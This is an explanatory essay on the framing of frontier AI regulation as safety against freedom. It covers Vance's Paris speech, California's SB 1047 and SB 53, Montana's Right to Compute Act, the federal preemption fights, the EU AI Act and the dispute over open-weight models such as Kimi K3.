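# Safety against freedom in arguments over frontier AI

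## What the argument says and the words it uses

People often frame arguments over advanced AI as a choice between safety and freedom. Governments, researchers and some companies want rules to prevent serious harm, such as tests before a system's release, limits on who may obtain it and, in some proposals, a halt to building anything stronger. Opponents answer that such rules take away people's freedom to build, publish and use a powerful new tool. US Vice President JD Vance gave one of the best-known versions of that answer in Paris on 11 February 2025.

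### Vance's speech in Paris

Vance was addressing the AI Action Summit, co-hosted by Emmanuel Macron of France and Narendra Modi of India. The series began in 2023 at Bletchley Park in England as the AI Safety Summit, which focused on the use of AI for weapons and cyberattacks and the loss of human control over AI. Vance began by shifting the subject from safety, saying he had come "to talk about AI opportunity" (transcript in Roll Call, *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris*, 2025). He also refused to sign the summit's final statement, Deseret News (2025) reported.

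In fifteen minutes he named several groups in danger, and the danger came from a different place each time.

| Who stands to lose | Who threatens them | What they would lose |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Start-ups and graduate students | "Overly precautionary" regulators, and large companies that ask for safety rules | The chance to build and compete |
| American technology companies | European rules on online content and personal data | Business abroad |
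| Ordinary adults | Governments that police misinformation, and organisations that build their politics into AI | Free speech and access to opinions |
| Countries that buy cheap subsidised technology | Authoritarian governments | Control of their own information networks |

Freedom here covers speech, enterprise and national strength. Vance treated them as one cause, but they can conflict. He promised to "close pathways to adversaries attaining AI capabilities", which in practice means restricting what American firms may sell and to whom. This policy, usually called nonproliferation, aims to reduce risk by limiting who can obtain a dangerous capability, so it restricts enterprise on grounds of safety. His promise to keep American AI free of ideological bias has a similar problem, since some official has to decide what counts as bias. In *Confronting Empty Humanism in AI Policy*, the legal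 scholar Blaszczyk (2025) thinks the White House's later version of that promise "may prove constitutionally suspect".

Vance was vaguer about safety. He accepted that the state should stop "a predator from preying on a child", but he rejected rules against misinformation and suspected that dominant companies ask for safety regulation to protect themselves from competitors. He did not mention AI escaping its operators' control or terrorists using it to make weapons. He came closest at the end, with a story about holding the sword of Lafayette, the French officer who fought in the American Revolution. He called such weapons dangerous in the wrong hands and "incredible tools for liberty and prosperity" in the right ones. He thereby conceded that AI may be dangerous, but he did not say whose hands are the right ones. He added that safety concerns do not all "go out the window".

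Supporters heard a coherent programme in Vance's Paris speech. *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda*, from the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, praises "permissionless innovation", the principle that people may build new things without first getting official permission. The French hosts were also closer to Vance's position than his tone suggested. They hoped to attract investment to Europe's own AI industry, according to Associated Press' *JD Vance rails against 'excessive regulation' of AI at Paris summit* (2025).

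Opposing sides also use the language of freedom. Blaszczyk points out that OpenAI used the term "freedom-focused" for a set of proposals that included a permissive reading of copyright law. The Motion Picture Association invoked free speech while asking for a stricter reading.

### Frontier and open-weight models

Most of these disputes concern a small number of AI models. A model is a program whose behaviour comes from billions of numbers (its parameters, or weights), which a developer sets by training it on large amounts of data. A frontier model is one at or near the highest level of capability at the time, so the models the term covers change. In March 2023 it meant OpenAI's GPT-4, which newer models have long since surpassed.

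Some developers keep a model's weights on their own computers and let customers send requests over the internet. The company can then watch for abuse, refuse requests, and change or withdraw the model. Others publish the weights, so anyone can download the model, run it on their own machines and alter it, and the developer cannot take it back. People can also train away the safeguards of these open-weight models. That is the main worry in *Beyond the binary*, a report from the think tank Centre for Future Generations, which otherwise credits open-weight models with wider access and breakthrough research.

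The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025), which a large group of experts writes for governments, put open-weight models less than a year behind the leading closed ones. If that holds, anyone will be able to download a model close to today's frontier within a year. The 2026 edition adds that misuse is harder to prevent and trace when the weights are public, according to a summary by IISD, a sustainable-development institute.

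### The pause letter and the manifesto

The best-known demand to slow down is *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter published on 22 March 2023 by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks. Its signatories, 31,810 to date, asked AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not, but no such pause happened.

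That October, Marc Andreessen, co-founder of a venture capital firm that invests in AI, argued the opposite in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (Andreessen, 2023). He called technology "liberatory" and wrote that any slowing of AI would lead to preventable deaths, which he described as "a form of murder". He also listed "existential risk" and "trust and safety" among the names for one long campaign against technology. He did not mention the letter, but his claim about slowing AI directly contradicts it.

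### What people mean by safety

In these arguments, "safety" can refer to three different aims. One is preventing accidents and loss of control, where the AI system does something its makers and users did not intend. Another is preventing misuse, where a person uses a working system to cause serious harm. The third is limiting offensive or false content, which is roughly what social media companies mean when they call their moderation departments "trust and safety".

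The British government had to separate misuse, loss of control and content in the week of Vance's speech, when it renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The United States renamed its own institute that June. The British technology secretary, Kyle (2025), told a parliamentary committee that the new name better reflected work on chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, all of which are misuse. A ministerial statement of the same date, which Parallel Parliament (2025) reproduces, still included a warning about risks "from the models themselves", meaning loss of control. The government dropped content, saying that the institute "will not focus on bias or freedom of speech", as Fortune (2025) reported. The line between misuse and content is not perfectly clear, though, because child sexual abuse, which is on Kyle's list, can consist of making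 or sharing an image.

People on both sides switch between these meanings without saying so, which can make an argument about one look like an argument about another.

The summit whose title Vance rejected had been largely about dangers like weapons and cyberattacks, but his example of what safety rules do to people concerned online content. He cited the Digital Services Act, the European Union's law on online platforms, which he said keeps adults from "an opinion that the government thinks is misinformation". That may be a fair complaint about the law, but it isn't evidence about a test of whether a model helps people make a pathogen. Deseret News wrote that Vance had called content moderation "authoritarian censorship", but in the transcript he uses the phrase for something American AI must not become a tool for.

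Andreessen had moved from loss of control to content four months before the manifesto. In *Why AI Will Save the World* (Andreessen, 2023), he wrote that "AI safety", the fear that AI would kill everyone, had given way to "AI alignment", which he took to mean the fear of hate speech and misinformation. He ended the passage with "don't let the thought police suppress AI". Researchers mostly use "alignment" for the older worry about getting a system to do what people intend, so his reading treats work on controlling machines as work on controlling speech. He knew that the two groups differed, since he noted that the original safety people resented the change. The writer Alan Jacobs, annotating the essay, used that difference against him, citing Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent voice on extinction risk, as someone with no interest in speech codes.

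The signatories of the pause letter asked whether we should let machines "flood our information channels with propaganda and untruth" and, three questions later, whether we should "risk loss of control of our civilization". They proposed one pause as the remedy for both. A reader who already suspected that AI safety was a pretext for policing speech could find some support in that pairing.

### Kinds of freedom

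Philosophers also distinguish kinds of freedom. Isaiah Berlin defined negative liberty as being able to act "unobstructed by others". A person is unfree to the degree that other people stop her from doing what she could otherwise do. He contrasted this with positive liberty, a person's mastery over herself, which plays little part in the AI dispute. Vance had negative liberty in mind when he complained of regulation that strangles new technology.

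Philip Pettit objected that a person can be unfree even if nobody interferes with her. *Digital Domination* (Hamilton 2025) gives the standard example of a slave whose kindly master never interferes but could do so at any moment. The slave will adjust his behaviour to keep the master kind. On Pettit's definition, one party dominates another to the extent that it has the capacity to interfere, with impunity and at will, in choices that the other is in a position to make. Non-domination, or republican liberty, is the absence of such power. It is stricter than negative liberty because having options is not enough if someone else can remove them with impunity. It is also looser, because some interference doesn't make a person less free. An alcoholic, for example, may thank the friend who locks the drinks cupboard. Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer, who defend the negative account, reply that it already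 covers the slave, since the master's power rules out combinations of actions, such as speaking his mind and then going about his day undisturbed.

Hamilton applies Pettit's test to the companies behind social media feeds and targeted advertising. These companies can influence what people think and do, and even how an election goes, while their users have almost no way to hold them to account. The same reasoning fits a company that can alter or cut off an AI service people have come to depend on.

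Empowerment is having the means to do something, not just being allowed to do it. Andreessen wrote in his June 2023 essay that AI art gives people without technical skills "the freedom to create and share their artistic ideas". These people were already allowed to make art, so "freedom" here means empowerment.

A rule can affect each of these freedoms differently. A ban on publishing the weights of the most capable models reduces negative liberty, because developers who want to publish them may not. It may barely change empowerment for most people, who lack the machines to run such a model and would use it through a company's website anyway. But it increases domination, because everyone then depends on a few companies that can change the terms or close an account, whereas nobody can shut off a copy that a user has downloaded. A rule that a company must give reasons and hear an appeal before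 it closes an account reduces the company's negative liberty but increases its customers' non-domination.

Licensing, under which nobody may build or release a model without official approval, always reduces developers' negative liberty. Its effect on domination depends on how the rules are written. If officials can refuse approval for any reason, developers are subject to the arbitrary power that Pettit described. If officials must apply published tests and a court can overrule them, the public gains a check on companies that previously were not accountable to any particular body.

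### Four positions

Most people in the dispute hold one of four views, and some hold two at once.

**Safety rules are the threat to freedom.** Vance, the R Street Institute and Andreessen hold this view, and Andreessen argues for it most fully. He expects restrictions to grow, because he concluded from the fights over social media that once a framework exists for suppressing even the worst content, agencies and pressure groups will use it to demand more. He also expects sincere reformers to provide cover for companies that want rules to keep out rivals, as he thinks happened when American banks that were "too big to fail" grew larger after the reforms that followed the 2008 crisis. He agrees that AI will help criminals, terrorists and hostile governments, so he differs from his opponents on misuse mainly about the remedy. He doesn't think loss of control is a danger because, he says, AI "doesn't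 have goals".

**Some freedom must be given up.** The signatories of the pause letter thought so. So do the 134,015 people who have signed the Future of Life Institute's 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence, AI far more capable than humans, until scientists broadly agree that developers can build it safely and the public strongly supports building it. They think the loss of freedom would be limited. The pause letter left most AI development alone, and its signatories cited human cloning as a technology that societies had already chosen to hold back. If Andreessen is right about loss of control, most of their case fails, which is why so much of the debate is about that question.

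**Safety is a condition of freedom.** *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (March 2026) lists human control, off-switches and limits on AI monopolies alongside freedom of speech, religious practice and association. Its signatories range from Steve Bannon, once Donald Trump's strategist, to Susan Rice, who was Barack Obama's national security adviser. They think people who lose control of the machines, or of the companies that own them, also lose self-government, a view close to Pettit's idea of freedom. But they also want the prohibition on superintelligence, which would still restrict some people's negative liberty.

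**The conflict depends on how people design the rules.** The Centre for Future Generations calls the choice between "open" and "closed" models a false binary. In *The Stories We Govern By*, Oldenburg and Papyshev compared Andreessen's manifesto with one text from a group that fears extinction and one from a group concerned with present harms such as surveillance and bias. They argue that all three texts present the technology's path as more or less settled, which narrows the choices that governments consider. They prefer pragmatic regulation. Because they compared only one text from each camp, their study is better evidence of how the arguments work than of what governments did in response. Open-weight models are the difficult case for the view that the conflict depends on rule design, because a legislature can amend a bad licensing law but nobody can recall published weights. Some of the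 choice therefore has to be made before the evidence is available.

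## How the argument shaped AI safety laws

California's legislature was the first to debate safety and freedom clause by clause. In February 2024 Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced Senate Bill 1047, which would have made developers of the most expensive AI models legally responsible for guarding against catastrophes. Both houses passed it that August, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. On 29 September 2025 he signed another Wiener bill, SB 53. Comparing the two bills helps show how much the freedom argument depends on a law's wording and how much it depends on the surrounding politics.

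### What SB 1047 required

SB 1047 aimed mainly to prevent people from misusing models to cause serious harm and, to a lesser degree, to ensure that models stayed under control. It did not address false or offensive content. Zoe Lofgren, a Democratic member of Congress from California, criticised this omission because she thought misinformation and discrimination were better-proven dangers.

The bill covered a model if its training used a very large amount of computing power (more than 10^26 arithmetic operations) and cost over $100 million. Someone who adapted an existing model through further training, known as fine-tuning, came under the bill only after spending more than $10 million. Kohler (2024), in *All Eyes on Sacramento*, sets out the main duties of a developer above those thresholds:

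- take reasonable care not to cause or enable a "critical harm", such as mass deaths from a biological weapon or a major cyberattack on critical infrastructure
- write a safety plan, follow it and publish a redacted copy
- assess before release whether the model could cause such a harm
- keep the ability to shut down every copy under the developer's control
- hire an outside auditor each year

Companies that rented out large computing clusters also had to check who their customers were, and employees who reported dangers gained legal protection.

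Supporters of the bill thought this took away very little freedom. Most large developers had already promised to test their models, in commitments that the White House arranged in 2023 and in others made at a summit in Seoul in 2024. Under American negligence law, companies already have to take reasonable care that their products don't hurt people. But a promise differs from a duty that a state can enforce. Kohler and Klaus (2024), who are sympathetic to the bill, accept in *A Heated California Debate Offers Lessons for AI Safety Governance* that it would have widened California's authority over companies that refused to test.

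### Which objections were true

Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed the bill, as did Andreessen's venture capital firm, Andreessen Horowitz, and the start-up funder Y Combinator. They argued that it would slow innovation and hurt American competitiveness. Opponents also argued that people would lose the freedom to publish models, to start companies and to do research without fear of prison. One critic wrote that a new state agency could jail developers for "the thoughtcrime of doing AI research".

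Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024) checked several of these claims against the bill shortly before the governor's deadline.

| Claim | The text when critics made the claim | What legislators changed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Developers must guarantee that no use of a model could cause a catastrophe | "Reasonable assurance", defined as less than "full certainty or practical certainty" | Replaced it with "reasonable care" |
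| Developers could go to jail for failing to foresee misuse | Perjury penalties, which apply only to statements the person knows to be false | Replaced perjury with civil liability for lying |
| The shutdown duty would kill open-weight models | One clause covered only copies the developer controlled, while another covered any "covered model" | Limited both clauses to models the developer controls |
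| Start-ups and academics must comply | Duties only above the cost thresholds | Nothing, since the thresholds already excluded them |

Brookings counts three of the four claims as misrepresentations and calls the one about shutdown ambiguous. That seems right to me as a reading of the text, though Brookings is generous to the bill on the claim about start-ups. That claim was weak by the summer, but the original bill measured only computing power, which gets cheaper every year. Its test would eventually have caught small firms, so legislators added the cost threshold.

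Other objections were sound. Under the 16 May version, the original developer stayed liable for a model no matter how much outsiders altered it. Even after legislators repaired the shutdown clause, the bill put open-weight release at some risk. Brookings notes that a determined person could strip the safeguards from the open models of 2024 in 45 minutes for less than $2.50, so a jury might well have found that publishing a dangerous model fell short of reasonable care. Brookings replies, correctly, that developers already face the same finding under existing negligence law, but a statute that spells out the duty and lets the attorney general sue makes such a case much more likely.

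People who agreed on what the bill said could still disagree about whether it was a good law. Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist, predicted that developers would avoid building on any model that its maker could switch off. Lofgren thought the science of AI safety was too immature to write into law. OpenAI thought the federal government should handle weapons risks.

The record fits poorly with Vance's and Andreessen's charge of "regulatory capture", the worry that big companies use safety rules against rivals. Three of the biggest developers fought the bill, which exempted the small firms they would supposedly have wanted to burden. Anthropic, which gave the bill measured support late on, did shape the text. At its request, legislators stopped the attorney general from suing over careless safety practices until a critical harm was imminent or had happened, which Brookings thinks significantly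 weakened the bill. But the change loosened a rule on Anthropic itself rather than creating a barrier against competitors.

The false claims probably affected the law anyway. Brookings thinks the misreading of "reasonable assurance" contributed to the term's removal. The standard that remained was likely less rigorous, but courts have centuries of practice in applying it. Kohler and Klaus partly blame the drafting. The perjury clause added little protection, since prosecutors rarely win perjury cases, and it let opponents raise the prospect of programmers going to jail.

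In his veto message, Newsom objected to SB 1047 on different grounds from most of its critics. He argued that the bill singled out models by size and cost, when smaller specialised ones might prove just as dangerous, and that it could give the public "a false sense of security". He also promised to work on a replacement.

### SB 53: what survived

Newsom asked a group of academics for advice, and Li, the veto's most prominent academic supporter, was one of its three leaders. In its June 2025 report, the group recommended that developers disclose their safety practices, report incidents and protect whistleblowers. Wiener rewrote SB 53 along those lines.

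| Subject | SB 1047 as passed | SB 53 as signed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who is covered | Over 10^26 operations and $100 million in training cost | Over 10^26 operations, with the heaviest duties only for firms with revenue above $500 million |
| Safety plan | Write, follow and publish | Kept |
| Duty of reasonable care | Yes, with a bar on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk | Dropped |
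| Shutdown ability | Yes | Dropped |
| Outside audit | Every year | Dropped, though large developers must disclose how far they used outside evaluators |
| Serious incidents | Report to the attorney general within 72 hours | Report to the state emergency office within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Whistleblowers | Protected | Kept |
| Checks on cloud customers | Yes | Dropped |
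| Public computing cluster | Planned | Kept |
| Penalties | A share of the model's training cost, if harm resulted | Up to $1 million per violation |

SB 53 is stronger than its predecessor in requiring large developers to periodically send the state a summary of the risks from models they use only internally. Otherwise, it replaces duties to prevent harm with duties to disclose. A developer may still publish the weights of any model, provided it has disclosed how it assesses the risks.

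Several parties changed position. Anthropic, which had given SB 1047 measured support, fully endorsed SB 53. Meta, which had fought SB 1047, called SB 53 a positive step, and OpenAI welcomed its provision for deferring to federal standards. Andreessen Horowitz said the law took some account of start-ups but still objected that it regulated how people develop AI, which the firm thought would entrench the largest companies.

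Better design explains much of this. Wiener dropped the clauses that had drawn the most accurate objections about freedom, and the companies that softened were those that would have had to obey those clauses. Design explains Newsom's change less well. He signed SB 53 even though it also selects models by size, which was his stated objection to SB 1047. By then he had his own expert report, European rules already required similar disclosures from the same companies, and Congress had just tried to stop states from legislating at all. Two bills are too few to separate these causes cleanly. Andreessen Horowitz's position is the most informative, because the firm opposed both bills though neither would have burdened it directly. It objected to the principle of regulating development, so no threshold could have satisfied it.

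New York, like California, started with a bill that carried heavier penalties and ended with a disclosure law. The RAISE Act, which the legislature passed in June 2025, originally set fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes and signed it in December with safety and reporting duties for major frontier developers and maximum fines of $1 million and $3 million (LexisNexis, *NY’s New AI Safety Bill & More*, 2025). An analysis on JD Supra calls California's SB 53 a "de facto standard-setter".

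### The right to compute

Montana's law sets out what the government must prove before restricting developers, rather than what developers must do. Daniel Zolnikov, a Republican state senator, sponsored it, and Governor Greg Gianforte signed it on 16 April 2025. The idea came from the Frontier Institute, a free-market think tank on whose board Zolnikov sits, according to Pluribus News' *Montana emerges as tech policy leader*. Two years earlier, he had passed a similar law protecting Bitcoin miners.

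The Montana Legislature's *Right to Compute Act* (2025) covers any government action that restricts people's ability to own or use "computational resources" for lawful purposes. That term takes in hardware, software, algorithms, cryptography and machine learning. Such a restriction must be "demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to fulfill a compelling government interest". In practice a government defending a rule has to show three things:

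1. The interest is "of the highest order" in protecting the public.
2. The rule is actually needed to serve it.
3. No less restrictive rule would do.

American courts call this strict scrutiny and generally reserve it for rights such as free speech. Someone who challenges an ordinary business regulation usually has to show that it has no rational basis, which is very hard. Under strict scrutiny the government has to justify the regulation instead, and it often loses, as MultiState's *Montana is the First State to Guarantee Computational Freedom* (2025) explains. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute likes the law for this reason. He told a reporter that innovators "are innocent until proven guilty" (R Street Institute's *Right to compute bills push back on AI regulation*).

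The Act leaves room for a good deal of regulation. Its list of compelling interests includes fraud, deepfakes that a person knowingly distributes, nuisances from data centres, and risk plans for power stations and other critical infrastructure that AI controls. The Act also requires the operators of such infrastructure to write a risk plan. Zolnikov's original bill would also have required them to be able to take control back from the AI, but legislators removed that provision, which was similar to the shutdown clause that caused so much trouble in California.

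The list doesn't include catastrophic misuse or loss of control, but it isn't exhaustive, and a state could plausibly argue that preventing mass deaths is an interest of the highest order. The state would still have to show that its rule is "demonstrably" necessary, and evidence of that tends to arrive after the harm. A court applying the test strictly would therefore side with the developer for as long as experts disagree about the danger. People who think the purpose of safety law is to take precautions early will see this as the Act's main defect, while its supporters see it as the main benefit.

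The Act constrains the state legislature less than it seems to, because it is an ordinary statute. A later legislature can repeal it, make an exception or declare some use of computers unlawful, which would take that use outside the Act's protection. Cities and counties cannot do this. In October 2026 Missoula's city council adopted an ordinance to keep data centres from expanding within city limits (Weiss, 2026, *Missoula AI company sues city over data center regulations*). A local company, CubCloud AI, sued on the ground that the ban violates the Right to Compute Act, which its sponsors had presented as protecting citizens from government (Fairbanks, 2026, *Missoula AI company sues city over data center restrictions*). Local officials had already complained that the law was limiting what they could do (Vanderby, 2026, *How MT's Right to Compute Act stymies data center regulation*).

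Legislators in New Hampshire tried both a strong and a weak version of a right to compute. The strong version was a constitutional amendment saying that the right to use computing resources "shall not be infringed", the Second Amendment's phrase about guns. The New Hampshire General Court's *relating to the right to compute* (2025) shows that a committee voted 17–0 against it and the House killed it on 7 January 2026. The weak version was a statute like Montana's. ALEC Action, a conservative lobbying group, stressed in its letter *Support for New Hampshire HB 1124, Relative to the Right to Compute* (2026) that the statute would still permit rules against scams and deepfakes. The House passed the bill in March, but the Senate sent it for further study in May, and it did not become law. The House was evidently more comfortable with a right that it could later amend, although different committees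 handled the two measures, which may explain some of the difference.

### The fight over federal preemption

Developers who disliked state laws had a more direct remedy, which was to ask Congress to override them through federal preemption. A moratorium is a little different because it only suspends the states' power for a time and need not put any federal rule in its place (Center for American Progress, 2025). *The People Have Spoken* (Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka, 2025) reports that when the White House invited comments on AI policy in early 2025, industry tended to ask for preemption, while civil society groups asked for accountability and safeguards.

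Supporters of preemption say that fifty sets of state rules restrict the freedom to innovate, above all for small firms that can't afford the lawyers to follow them all. Opponents also argue from freedom, saying that the people of a state should be able to govern themselves. That argument appeals to many Republicans, and so does the argument from child safety, because states had written most of the new laws on chatbots and sexual deepfakes.

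In May 2025 the House passed a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws as part of a large budget bill. Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, negotiated a five-year version with exceptions for child safety, but it would still have barred laws that put an undue burden on AI. Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, accepted the compromise, then decided that it left children and musicians exposed. On 1 July the Senate voted 99–1 to remove the moratorium. Many senators who supported preemption joined the majority once the deal had collapsed, so opposition to preemption was weaker than the vote suggests.

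A second attempt at preemption, through the annual defence bill, failed in December 2025. The House majority leader, Steve Scalise, conceded that the bill wasn't the "best place" for it. Transformer's *Another preemption defeat shows the AI industry is fighting a losing battle* attributes both defeats to the lack of a meaningful federal standard. Whitford (2025), in *Year-end AI law preemption push faces bipartisan opposition from states*, reported that a Democratic state senator from Connecticut had called preemption without such a standard "legislative malpractice".

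The administration then tried to proceed without Congress. On 11 December 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which told the attorney general to create a task force to sue states over their AI laws and threatened to withhold some broadband money from states with "onerous" ones. The order also asked officials to draft a federal law that would preempt state AI laws, except those on child safety. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy statement under which federal rules would override laws such as Colorado's AI Act where the two conflict. EPIC, a privacy group, argues that neither a president nor an agency can erase a state law. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) traces the dispute step by step.

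Colorado weakened its AI law before any court had settled the question. The state's 2024 Act had required safeguards against discrimination by AI systems. Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department both sued, and on 14 May 2026 Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement that relies mostly on notices to consumers. The lawsuits were not the only pressure on the state, which had already postponed the Act once under pressure from local businesses.

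Congress has since moved toward setting a federal standard in return for limits on the states, a trade that the earlier attempts lacked. The main bill is the FRONTIER Act, which Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced in July 2026 with Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, among its cosponsors. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) reports that the bill would require risk plans, incident reports and independent audits, with more duties for larger developers. California dropped audits from SB 53, so on this point Obernolte's bill is stricter than the state law it would displace.

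In exchange, states could not impose "new substantive obligations" on developers in transparency, auditing and incident reporting, the subjects of SB 53 and the RAISE Act. States would keep their general laws, their protections for minors and their rules for businesses that use AI. According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), an earlier draft by the same two members would have limited preemption to three years, and a safety group was already complaining that the plan did too little about advanced AI.

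On 19 November Trahan proposed "floor preemption", under which federal law would override weaker state laws but leave more protective ones in force. The Clean Air Act works in much the same way. Floor preemption would satisfy many of the states' defenders, but developers would lose most of what they want from preemption, since a company would still have to track every state with stricter rules.

As of early December 2026, no federal law overrides state AI laws. Saxena (2026) found in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that eleven AI bills had cleared committee by mid-September, but none had reached the House floor. Democrats will control both chambers from January, and Smith (2026) thinks in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* that a federal standard is now possible, though she doesn't expect it to end the patchwork of state laws.

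### Campaign money in 2026

Both sides of the preemption fight spent heavily on the midterm elections through super PACs, committees that may raise unlimited sums as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future wants light regulation and one national rulebook. Its donors include Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Public First wants stronger safeguards and has significant backing from Anthropic. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 congressional races.

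The largest contest was a June primary in New York. Leading the Future spent over $8.1 million against Alex Bores, a co-author of the RAISE Act, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) puts the combined figure a little lower, at $21.3 million. Bores came second to Micah Lasher, who also campaigned on AI safety, so the result was not a defeat for safety law.

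After that the networks grew cautious, and by late October only 5 percent of their direct spending had gone to contested general election races. Most of the Republicans either network backed in the closest races lost. The ads were often not about AI. Koltai (2026), in *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs*, found one AI-funded ad praising a Democrat in Utah because he "fought back against MAGA" and another calling a Texas Republican a "MAGA warrior". Voters learned nothing about preemption from those ads, so the election results are poor evidence of what the public thinks about safety and freedom in AI.

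### The European comparison

By contrast, the European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, sets out in its first article to protect health, safety and fundamental rights together while supporting innovation. It bans some uses of AI, such as social scoring and scraping faces from the internet to build recognition databases, because they threaten liberty. It regulates "high-risk" uses, including hiring, credit and policing, partly to prevent discrimination. Since August 2025, developers of the most capable general-purpose models have had to assess and reduce serious risks.

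In Pettit's terms, the Act treats companies and governments as possible sources of domination, and regulation as a protection against both. The protection against governments is incomplete, because the Act exempts national security and lets police use live facial recognition in public for some serious crimes. Developers lose some negative liberty in Europe, as they do under any binding rule, but there they can't easily present themselves as the only people whose freedom is at stake.

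Those pressing to loosen the Act have therefore mostly appealed to competitiveness. In the week of Vance's Paris speech, the European Commission announced that it would withdraw a separate proposal on liability for harm from AI. In July 2025 dozens of European companies asked for a two-year pause, and that November the Commission proposed delaying the high-risk rules, to December 2027 for most uses and August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The Parliament and the member states' governments both backed later dates in spring 2026. More than a hundred civil society groups appealed to freedom to defend the regulation, condemning the Commission's wider package, which also touched data protection, as a rollback of fundamental rights.

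The delay covered the Act's rules on hiring, credit and policing, which are the parts most concerned with rights, but not its duties on the most capable models.

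## The dispute over open-weight models

The argument between safety and freedom is sharpest over open-weight models, which California's SB 53 left developers free to publish. A person who runs a model on her own computer can keep her questions private, and no company can change the model or take it away. For the same reasons, no company can detect or stop her if she uses it to plan an attack. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026), Britain's AI Security Institute says open models have real benefits but warns that publishing one with dangerous abilities creates a "persistent and irreversible risk of misuse".

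### The case for publishing weights

People who fear their own government may have the most to gain from open-weight models. Alex Gladstein, who trains activists with the Human Rights Foundation, makes their case in the Journal of Democracy's *Why Open-Weight AI Models Are Critical for Freedom* (November 2026). He imagines a dissident in Iran, India or Thailand who has one night to plan a protest and can't finish without AI. If she uses ChatGPT or Claude, her plans go to a company's servers, where the company can read them, a government can ask for them, and a spy or a rogue employee can steal them. Closed services also usually require a credit card from a trusted bank, which by his account shuts out billions of people. An open-weight model running on her own laptop avoids both problems.

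She is in a position like that of Pettit's slave with the kindly master, because the company may never hand over her messages but she has to plan as if it might. Gladstein thinks activists can't simply do without AI, because the governments they oppose already use it for surveillance and censorship. He has seen activists use AI to build online museums for political prisoners, apps for the families of jailed dissidents and ways to communicate when the internet is down.

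Gladstein concedes that models small enough for a phone can't yet run the assistants that activists need. The largest open-weight models are far too big for a home computer. Kimi K3, the Chinese model that set off the dispute of 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters, so a dissident would have to use it on somebody else's server. She could pick a host she trusts more than OpenAI or Anthropic, but she would still have to trust that host. A rule that covered only the most capable models would therefore leave most of what Gladstein describes unaffected, at least for now. It might still affect his activists indirectly, since developers often make good small models by training them on the output of large ones.

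Businesses worry about depending on a supplier. If they hold the weights, the supplier can't raise the price or withdraw the model. Open models are also cheaper. When UK AISI ran long simulated cyberattacks, each run cost roughly $85 with Anthropic's closed model Opus 4.6, compared with $46 for Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and $1.19 for DeepSeek V4-Pro, both open Chinese models. Open models account for around 80 percent of traffic on OpenRouter, a marketplace that matches users to models, according to the libertarian magazine *Reason*. *Open AI in the Wild* (2026) explains that having the weights also lets outside researchers test a model's defences and study its workings more thoroughly. The same paper cites critics who think openness has done little to spread the power to develop AI, since that still takes a data centre.

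Meta was for years the best-known American company to make the competition argument. In a July 2024 essay, its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote that open models would keep power from concentrating in a few companies. A year later, in a statement on "personal superintelligence", he promised to put that power in people's hands, but added that Meta would have to be careful about what it published. A powerful assistant run by Meta can empower people but leave them dependent on the company. Meta nevertheless signed the industry's letter defending open weights in July 2026.

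### Kimi K3 and the letter of 24 July

Moonshot AI, a start-up in Beijing, announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. Fortune's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 pushes Chinese AI into Fable-level territory* (2026) called it the largest open-weight language model available, though Moonshot did not plan to publish the weights until 27 July. Independent rankings put Kimi K3 among the world's top three models, but Moonshot said it trailed the strongest closed ones.

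Within days, officials in Washington were weighing restrictions. They had several old plans to draw on, which Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) describes. In 2025 officials had considered:

- putting Chinese AI companies on the Entity List, which would in effect cut off American access without a licence
- issuing a security warning to discourage American companies from using Chinese models
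- letting American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed security and accepted liability for breaches
- using the Commerce Department's powers over domestic supply chains

Colleagues who feared stifling innovation had stopped all of these plans, but some had since left. David Sacks, an outside adviser to the White House, objected publicly that the leading closed laboratories wanted the government to "eliminate their open-source competition".

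Other officials then accused Moonshot of theft. Michael Kratsios, President Trump's technology adviser, defended open models but said that Moonshot had copied American ones through distillation, which means training one model on the output of another. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said sanctions were "on the table", according to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026). The accusation gave the administration grounds to act against Kimi K3 without objecting to its openness. However, *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026) quotes Dean Ball, a senior OpenAI employee, who doubted that distillation could account for Kimi K3's performance.

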